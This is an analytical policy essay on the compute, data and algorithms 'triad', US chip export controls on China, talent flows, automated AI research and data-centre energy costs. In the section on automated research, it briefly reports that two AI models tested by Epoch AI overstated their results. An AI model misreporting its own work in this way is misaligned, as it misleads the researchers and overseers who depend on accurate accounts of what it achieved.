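The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. By this measure, Heim's forecast of parity in 2025 overestimated China's progress.

Three months later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it on Arena, where users compare answers from different models. The headline was an overstatement, because user preferences are a narrow measure of ability and Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June. In November Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months.

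Comparisons of public models can also understate the lead. CAISI's comparison covers the best publicly released models, so it leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected partners that April.

The gap is close to what one would expect from the shortage of compute. If effective compute is a simple product, as assumed earlier, a country that always has a seventh to a ninth of the leader's compute should be about 10 or 11 months behind. The published estimates are a little lower. This is closer agreement than one should expect from a calculation that treats each country as one laboratory and ignores copying. Still, it suggests that compute matters about as much as people who rely on the triad think, and that Chinese companies have made up for only a small part of their disadvantage.

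The trend is less favorable to the controls. DW says China has gone from being up to five years behind to just a few months behind. The five-year figure is rough, but Heim also thought the gap had narrowed slightly in 2024, two years after the controls began.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

Many people concluded that the controls had failed when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 put the training cost at $5.6 million, far less than people expected for a model of that quality.

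DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 comes from multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this covers the final training but not earlier research or failed experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. DeepSeek later reported $294,000 for R1, but this covered only the extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model. Neither figure is what a new company would have to spend to produce such a model from scratch.

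V3 was still very efficient. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times the compute of GPT-3, but less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model of similar ability released five months earlier. Some of the savings came from working around the effects of US export controls. Nvidia had reduced the speed at which its H800 chips exchange data to meet the 2022 limits, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while they waited for data.

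But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. Heim adds that the company reportedly had 20,000 A100 chips from before the controls. V3 is therefore good evidence that skilled engineers can save a lot of compute and that the first version of the rules was badly designed, but it is little help in judging what DeepSeek could have done without good chips.

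A newer example is GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the Chinese company Z.AI released in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports Z.AI's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Companies often make favorable claims about their own models, but if this one is even partly true, better methods are still replacing a good deal of compute.

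There is disagreement about how long that can continue. Hwang warned in 2018 that worry about access to chips could push researchers toward methods that need fewer of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favor of tighter controls, argues that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. A shortage probably gives researchers more reason to look for efficient methods but also leaves them fewer chips for the experiments.

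### Renting, smuggling and stockpiling

Chinese companies can also get access to chips that the United States doesn't want them to have. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Renting chips there was attractive because it was legal and the companies didn't have to hide any servers.

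Smuggling is harder to measure. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. These cases show that large-scale smuggling is possible, but nobody can calculate the total from the cases investigators happen to find.

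Chinese chipmakers also bought large quantities of foreign equipment while they still could. SEMI, the industry's trade association, counted about $50 billion of equipment sales to China in 2024, over 40 percent of the world total. An export ban can't remove machines already in Chinese factories, but the machines need spare parts and regular servicing, which is why Anthropic wants to restrict those too.

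### Copying a finished model

The most direct way around a shortage of chips is to start from a model that someone else has trained, because it already embodies the compute, data and algorithms that went into it. Training DeepSeek V3, for example, took 2.79 million chip-hours and produced a file of about 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file can run or adapt the model without repeating the training.

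Anyone can legally download an open-weight model for free. If the weights are secret, someone who steals them gets the same benefit, and Heim argued that poor security at American laboratories could undermine the controls completely. He made a similar point about methods. An engineer who hears a laboratory's best ideas at a party in San Francisco may gain as much as they would from having many more chips.

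Distillation copies less of the model, but it requires only the model's answers. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. In the triad, the replies count as data, and they are unusually valuable because another company has already used the compute needed to make them good. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to Chinese companies doing this to its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal.

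The triad doesn't cover any of this because it lists what goes into training but not the model that comes out. A government could successfully restrict all three inputs, and a rival could still obtain the trained model. Sastry and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the trained model to their table as an output. But according to Morrison Foerster, the November US rule that restricted remote access to chips also removed the diffusion rule's controls on model weights.

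Companies are now the main obstacle to distillation, and there are signs that their safeguards are having an effect. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Restricting access can therefore prevent distillation only if every company with a strong model does it.

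A developer with a perfect copy of a model still needs chips to run it. Anthropic adds that distillation itself takes some compute. Copying therefore weakens the controls more as a way to stop China from having a capable model than as a way to limit how many people or AI agents can use it at once.

### Has China replaced the chips?

Flynn predicted in 2020 that if the United States restricted chips before it had strong controls on chipmaking equipment, China would invest in its own factories, buy the equipment abroad, and stop depending on foreign chips. China did invest in factories and buy equipment abroad, but so far it still depends on foreign chips.

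Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, which would mean that China can train a large model without Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of Meituan's claim as an open question.

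But there are far too few of these chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The main bottleneck at present is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period.

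This means that smuggled memory wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that in 2028 Huawei smuggles in ten times as much memory as China makes. It would then have 11 times its domestic supply, about the same as Nvidia, but its chips would do only a ninth as much computing with it:

11 / (11 × 9) ≈ 11 percent of Nvidia's output

Huawei's chips are weaker because the company can't use the most advanced manufacturing. Its suppliers can make chips in the 5 to 7 nanometer class but have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip with this design won't arrive until 2030. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips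 where they can get them.

The result still fits Flynn's view that the machines matter most. China could buy many of the older machines and made a large number of decent chips. Its factories got stuck at about the point where they need the newest lithography machines, which China couldn't buy.

The controls are also not the only reason for China's effort. Anthropic points out that the government's Made in China 2025 plan and its large chip fund began years before them. The controls did bring Huawei more customers. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia chips have to put up with Huawei's software, and their complaints help Huawei improve it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always meant to limit China's AI rather than its chip industry. On that view, a stronger Huawei is a drawback of the policy, but the policy fails only if Huawei gives China about as much compute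 as it would otherwise have bought.

### The case for and against the controls

Anthropic bases its case on what Chinese companies do and what their executives say. The companies would have little reason to smuggle chips or train models in Southeast Asia if compute weren't scarce. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories blame the controls for the shortage. An executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. Anthropic thinks closing the remaining loopholes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

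Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from their difficulties. Its argument could also fit any result, since it credits the controls when Chinese models are behind and blames loopholes when they are close. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding such beliefs on faith and ignoring contrary evidence. That is too harsh, because the claim about loopholes can be tested. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies should slow down noticeably when they lose access to a loophole. Moonshot seems to expect this. According to people familiar with the matter, it thinks the time between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing.

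Anthropic also claims that the other inputs are "irrelevant" without enough compute, but compute and algorithms are also irrelevant without enough data. The same objection applies to Buchanan's argument about GPT-3.

Triolo's mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review makes the best case against the chip controls. He argues that DeepSeek released its models despite the controls and that Huawei is rebuilding China's whole chip supply chain. He puts the damage to chip and equipment companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting rare earths and other critical minerals. He also thinks the policy makes it harder to agree on AI safety and gives China more reason to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

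Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. DeepSeek's success owed a lot to chips that the rules allowed at the time. Triolo doesn't show how he estimated the damage, and Nvidia at least has done well. In the quarter when its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, its revenue from data-center computing was $33.8 billion, 50 percent higher than a year earlier. The risks to Taiwan and to safety agreements are more serious but much harder to measure.

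The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Anthropic accepts that Chinese models are close behind, and Triolo doesn't need to deny that the controls cause some delay. They disagree about whether a lead of several months justifies the controls, and whether the United States could make it much longer. A few months may be long enough to prevent a dangerous use of AI by repairing the software that a new model can attack, but it is too short to settle which country has the stronger economy or military.

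### What would have happened without them?

We can't observe what China would have done if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, but there are reasons to think it would not have matched American spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's compute shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

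Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, noted in the 2024 interview with Heim that chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States, which is odd if they were scarce. The big Chinese technology companies, apart from ByteDance, had also not increased their investment steadily the way American ones had. Miller suggested that they might have doubted there was a market, or feared that a chatbot would say something embarrassing about Xi Jinping. At that time, low demand may have held Chinese companies back more than the controls did.

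This explanation is much less convincing for 2026, when Chinese companies were renting chips across Southeast Asia. But their lower investment is itself partly a result of the controls. A company that can't buy good chips will plan to spend less on them, and if it can't serve many users as a result, it will earn less to invest. So comparing budgets can't cleanly separate the effect of money from the effect of export controls.

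The remote-access rule may provide better evidence, since it removes a large and fairly well-measured source of compute at a known date. If Chinese companies release large models less often after February 2027 and American companies don't slow down, that will be strong evidence that chips were the constraint. However, American companies were improving their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, which could also slow Chinese releases. Both explanations already apply to Z.AI's delayed model.

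## Is talent a fourth input?

People often propose additions to the triad, such as talent, energy, capital and deployment. All of these matter to AI, but so do many other things, and a longer list isn't automatically more useful to a government. A proposed addition is worth treating as a separate input if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Can it be scarce in a country that has plenty of compute, data and algorithms?
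- Does it have its own lever, which a government would miss by looking only at the triad?
- Is it hard to buy? If a country can get more of it just by spending more, what the country really lacks is money.

Talent, meaning people who can build and run AI systems, can be scarce even when compute, data and algorithms are not. Separate policies affect its supply, and acquiring more of it takes time, even with money. But the work these people do is becoming easier to buy, because AI systems now do part of the research, and anyone with enough money and chips can run more of them.

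### Do researchers belong under algorithms?

Buchanan treated researchers as the source of algorithms, so he tied visas and universities to that input. The Aspen Institute (2024) also links talent to algorithms, calling it key to leadership in "the algorithm leg of the AI triad". This makes some sense, since people invent the methods.

But people also produce the other two inputs, which is why Sastry and colleagues list human capital separately. They cite an estimate that data labeling was a $5 billion market in 2023, with much of the work done in developing countries where wages are lower. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) adds the people who develop hardware and operate data centers. DeepSeek's papers show the same mix inside one company. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) counts 148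 people credited in the V3 paper with research and engineering and another 30 credited with data annotation.

*The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists talent alongside compute, energy and data, and divides it into four technical roles. Research scientists come up with new methods, and research engineers build the software for testing them. Data center engineers keep huge clusters of chips working together. Product engineers turn models into something people can use. The group's example of product engineering is ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, although programmers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020. The interface probably wasn't the only reason for this growth, because the model had also improved since 2020.

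Andrew Imbrie, who wrote *The New Fire* with Buchanan, says in Bocconi University's *Humans Lead the 'AI Triad'* that people underlie all three components. However, he includes legislators and ordinary citizens, so he is mostly talking about who is responsible for AI, not about the supply of skilled workers. Buchanan himself seems to have moved toward giving people more weight. In a later Foreign Affairs essay, he and Tantum Collins list international talent, energy and protection from spies among the things that American AI companies need the government's help to get.

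The classification matters because a country can download nearly every important published method for free and still have nobody who can keep 20,000 chips running for three months. If its government counts talent as part of algorithms, it will wrongly conclude that it has the talent it needs.

It may also overlook some useful policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants programs that train data center technicians within a year, and those technicians don't invent algorithms. The group credits the US government's AI Action Plan for training electricians and cooling technicians, but criticizes it for doing little to attract foreign researchers or track where researchers move.

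### Can people be the scarce input?

The transformer is a good example of talent mattering when enough compute and data were already available. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors used about as much of both as earlier researchers had. Buchanan could fairly reply that the missing input was an algorithm, but spending more on chips or text would not have been an obvious way to get it.

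The main survey evidence comes from *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), for which CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work. More of them named talent than compute as an important reason for a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they took up. Lack of data was a more common reason for rejecting a project than lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues found the same pattern in a later paper covering more than 500 responses to the survey.

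These answers are now mostly of historical interest. The survey ran in June and July 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the archive of the survey's materials. It covered the whole field, where most researchers never train a very large model. Respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it.

Musser, the report's lead author, wrote in The Hill that policy should fit all of AI rather than "a few important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable advice at the time, but those models have since become central to the industry. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* also said that growth in the largest models' computing needs was slowing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, however, training compute has kept rising, and the world's total AI computing capacity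 has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Frontier AI companies need surprisingly few people. In a June 2026 update to its DeepSeek study, the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on the company's seven main papers, 31 of whom had worked on all seven. Broad measures of a country's talent can therefore be misleading. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 PhDs in science and engineering in 2025 and the United States about 40,000. Both numbers are far larger than DeepSeek's staff, but only a few thousand people can do frontier AI work well, and few of the 77,000 will be among them.

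A smaller country could easily run short of talent. The United Arab Emirates can afford many chips, but Stanford HAI counts about 3,100 AI authors and inventors there, compared with 220,500 in the United States. That could still be enough to staff one good laboratory if it included the right few hundred people.

### Where the researchers work

China has gained a great deal of AI talent since 2019, mainly by keeping its own graduates. Most estimates use NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and count where the authors of accepted papers work:

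| Conference year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 42–46% | 27–28% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% |

The 2019 figures and the 2022 figures of 42 and 28 percent come from a Paulson Institute talent tracker, summarized in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The rest come from a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a think tank. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that they traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, using histories that researchers enter when they submit papers. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares for 2025 as 40.6 percent in China and 34.2 percent in the United States.

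The trend is too large to be a quirk of the samples, but the latest figures probably overstate China's lead. They include only people who publish conference papers, and the leading American companies have become more secretive. Google was the top workplace in 2022, but by 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. Google probably fell because its researchers publish less of their best work, since its research staff is unlikely to have become that much weaker in three years.

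Most Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 people from the 2019 sample who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were working for Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. A head count can understate the importance of these moves, because one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

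Fewer AI researchers now come to the United States in the first place. In 2019, 37 percent of the NeurIPS researchers with a first degree from China worked in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis by The Economist that puts that share at nearly 70 percent in 2025. Stanford HAI found that the United States' net gain of AI authors and inventors from other countries fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a 12-month rolling average. Its data leave out China, so the decline must have other causes as well.

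DeepSeek shows how much a company can do with people trained in its own country. Zegart and Johnston found in 2025 that 111 of the 201 DeepSeek authors whose careers they could trace had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, but 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States. In the 2026 update, 145 of 271 authors, or 53.5 percent, had only Chinese affiliations.

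The true share who never left China may be higher. The researchers matched authors to an automated catalog of publications, which can confuse people with the same name. Their results place some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people building language models. Confusing two people is more likely to add a foreign job to someone's record than to remove one. It would also inflate the citation counts of authors with American ties, whom the update calls the most accomplished group.

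These figures fit the view that talent matters, since China's models caught up a good deal while its share of researchers nearly quadrupled. But by 2025 more of these researchers worked in China than in the United States, and the best Chinese models were still behind, so China's main shortage is evidently something other than talent.

### Can a government buy researchers?

A company can hire researchers away from its competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after researchers in the United States. But this mostly moves the same people between companies, and training new ones takes years.

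A country can use money to recruit foreign researchers, as China has tried to do. Its government recruitment packages have included signing bonuses of more than $400,000, and over the past two years it has added research grants and a new visa for scientists. Still, the Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. Saudi Arabia is another rich country that wants AI talent, and Stanford HAI puts its net gain in 2025 at 3.1, compared with 26.0 for the United States on the same scale.

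Researchers also care about their colleagues, their families, whether they can work in their own language, and whether they will have chips to work with. A government can influence some of these, but Musser noted that talent policies can be politically charged and take a long time to work, unlike buying chips or blocking their sale. This may partly explain why the US government has done so much about chips and so little about researchers. It has also made hiring them harder, and the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled foreign workers.

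### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

China has many good researchers and too few chips, so it would like to know how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research, using a standard formula for how much research a company gets from compute, K, and labor, L. If both matter equally, it is

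F = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose a country starts with 100 units of each, which gives 100 units of research, and then loses nine tenths of its compute. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the country is left with

F = 1 / (½/10 + ½/100) ≈ 18

Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Research with a tenth of the compute | The same, with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to get back to 100 |
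|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46 | 354 | 251 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | No number is enough |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a country short of chips can compensate by hiring more researchers, and vice versa. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon add little without more compute because they have to share the same machines.

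If σ is low, chip controls seriously damage a rival's research, but losing researchers also seriously damages the country with the chips. The United States would then waste much of its roughly sevenfold to ninefold advantage in compute unless its laboratories could also hire enough good people. A government that supports chip controls because it believes σ is low should be especially reluctant to turn researchers away.

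Americans for Responsible Innovation says AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input", which amounts to the extreme case of an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0. That claim is hard to reconcile with the group's worry about China's strength in talent, because if the claim were true, more talent would not help China until it had more chips.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies respond when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute and σ is 2.58, a company should use about 28 percent more compute per employee. If σ is 0, that ratio should not change.

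Whitfill and Wu got both answers, depending on how they measured compute. With the ordinary measure, they estimated σ at 2.58. But researchers often need to test ideas at close to the size of the latest models, which keep growing. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while models become a hundred times larger, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could support, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is effectively 0.

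Neither number is reliable. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their head counts included staff who did no research. They didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the estimate near 0, because it means the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell below 1, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

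How far talent can make up for missing chips probably depends on the kind of research. An engineer can find a better way to filter text, or make chips exchange data faster, with fairly small tests. A new model design may do well in small tests and fail in large ones, or the reverse, as with the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. So Chinese researchers can probably make up for some of the missing chips, but they can do so least in the research that most helps very large models. The formula also covers only research. Training the finished model and serving it to users still take chips, regardless of the researchers' skill.

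### When compute does the research

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves, so a company can turn compute into something like additional staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

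The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to

$2,400 × 250 = $600,000 a year

OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. Still, compute is already a large part of the cost of employing a researcher, and a laboratory without chips can't offer researchers the same help.

AI systems are also getting better at deciding which experiments to run. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. It was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Such a model could be very valuable to a country short of chips because it would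 get more out of each experiment. However, running the model also takes chips.

The evidence that AI can invent new methods is much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

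Most of the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from just two discoveries. If that pattern continues, speeding up routine research will help less than one would expect from the number of completed tasks. But these tests involved particular models at particular times, and OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so invention may not stay a human job for long.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI could replace researchers. AI can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more of the work it can already do, or more capable, so that fewer tasks are left for people. The paper treats research tasks as complements, which makes capability especially important. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and an AI system can do 90 hours of that work almost instantly. The project still takes 10 hours.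 Making the AI ten times more efficient doesn't shorten the remaining work, and the people who can do that work become more valuable for as long as AI can't.

Once AI systems can do nearly everything a researcher does, the count of researchers depends mainly on chips. Whitfill and Wu model this by adding human researchers to the number of AI researchers that a company can run. Take one country with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 10,000 more. Its rival has twice as many people but only a ninth of the chips:

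- 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000
- 2,000 + 10,000/9 ≈ 3,100

The rival led by two to one before the AI researchers arrived and is now behind by about three and a half to one. On these assumptions, China would lose most of the benefit of keeping its graduates at home, and a ban on selling it chips would also limit how many researchers it could have. Talent would no longer be hard to buy for a country with access to chips, so there would be little reason to list it separately from compute.

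The larger research staff would still need chips for its experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore counts the compute that runs AI researchers separately from the compute that runs their experiments, since a shortage of either can slow progress. If σ is near 0, a laboratory that uses all its chips to run 10,000 AI researchers will make little progress, because it will have no chips left for their experiments.

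For a country cut off from new chips, the best hope is that automated AI researchers improve their own algorithms, so the same chips can run more of them and they can make further improvements. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, this process could keep speeding up, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the lack of experiments eventually holds it back. It could then speed up indefinitely only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Under that condition, human researchers could have started the process without AI.

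## Are energy and capital inputs of their own?

Energy is worth listing separately when a country wants to build data centers at home, because connecting a new power supply can take longer than buying the chips. Other countries can't use energy to hold back China, which has plenty of electricity. Capital pays for compute, data and researchers, so it limits the whole triad and doesn't belong in a list with the individual parts.

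The case for leaving energy and capital out of the triad is that compute already includes them. A chip must be bought, housed, cooled and powered before it can work, so a government that counts working chips has already counted the money and electricity they require.

The case for counting energy and capital as separate inputs is that the supply of compute can be held up at different points, and each problem needs a different fix. A subsidy for chip factories won't help a finished data center that has no grid connection. The developer needs a permit, a transformer or a transmission line, and the officials who deal with those rarely work in the ministry that deals with chips. Finance ministries and central banks are responsible for credit.

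Some analysts have changed the list. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* names the three inputs as chips, data and electricity. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), names talent, data and computing power. Both lists leave out algorithms, which is odd given how much past progress came from better methods.

### A one-gigawatt site

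Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of an American data center whose computing equipment can draw a gigawatt (a billion watts), about the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

The number of chips depends on the model of chip. In December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is at least 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment, so a gigawatt can run at most

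1,000,000 kW / 2 kW = 500,000 chips

The older H100 needs about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling, so the same site could hold up to 800,000 of them. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the chips themselves use about 40 percent of the power, with the rest going to servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71 percent of its maximum on average and that cooling and other losses add 14 percent. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the site uses

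1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,100 gigawatt-hours

which is as much as about 670,000 average American homes. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill comes to about $590 million. The construction costs below come from Epoch AI's database of large data centers:

| One-gigawatt site | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GB200 chips | Up to 500,000 |
| Computing hardware | $30 billion |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment and land | $14 billion |
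| Total yearly cost, with the hardware and building spread over their useful lives | $8.5 billion |
| Electricity, included in the yearly cost | $0.6 billion |

Electricity is only about 7 percent of the yearly cost. The useful life of the chips matters far more. The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill. Nobody knows which lifespan is closer.

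Cheap electricity is therefore only a small advantage, but having no electricity is very costly. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, owning computing hardware costs about 24 percent of its price each year, so leaving $30 billion worth of chips idle for a year would waste about $7.2 billion. Chips seldom sit idle on that scale, because developers usually take delivery of them at the end of construction. More often, developers lose revenue because a site opens late.

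Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center, a tenth the size of the one above. In the model, opening a year late costs an American site about $550 million over its lifetime, while doubling the price of its electricity costs $441 million. A developer should therefore be willing to pay twice the normal price for power to open a year sooner. They acknowledge that the model relies on many guesses about private contracts and future revenue, but its estimates would have to be very wrong for electricity prices to be the main concern.

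### Is the United States running out of power?

Many people in the industry think power is now the tightest limit on American AI. CSIS calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on computing capacity in the United States. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, has called power the biggest single constraint on AI. In International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026), Hari Vasudevan, whose company sells AI software to utilities, says "the bottleneck clearly is electricity". According to the article, chips remain a bottleneck too.

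The grid is certainly slow. Works in Progress reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. A large data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, on the estimate of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so developers can finish one long before a new plant is ready to supply it. They give several reasons for the delay:

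- Wind and solar projects are smaller and more numerous than older power plants, and grid operators designed their approval process for the older kind.
- Large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five.
- American companies built about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 between 2012 and 2016.

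In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) nevertheless thinks the United States will probably be able to keep up. His main argument is that a company that will pay $30 billion for computing hardware can afford to pay extra for power, and somebody will sell it. American electricity generation has been flat for decades mostly because demand was flat too.

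Developers can also avoid the grid by generating power on site. Elon Musk's xAI opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days by bringing in gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site generation can save a year or more. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028, and on-site gas works better for sites of a few hundred megawatts than for the largest ones. Gas turbines also pollute. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, near xAI's turbines in Memphis.

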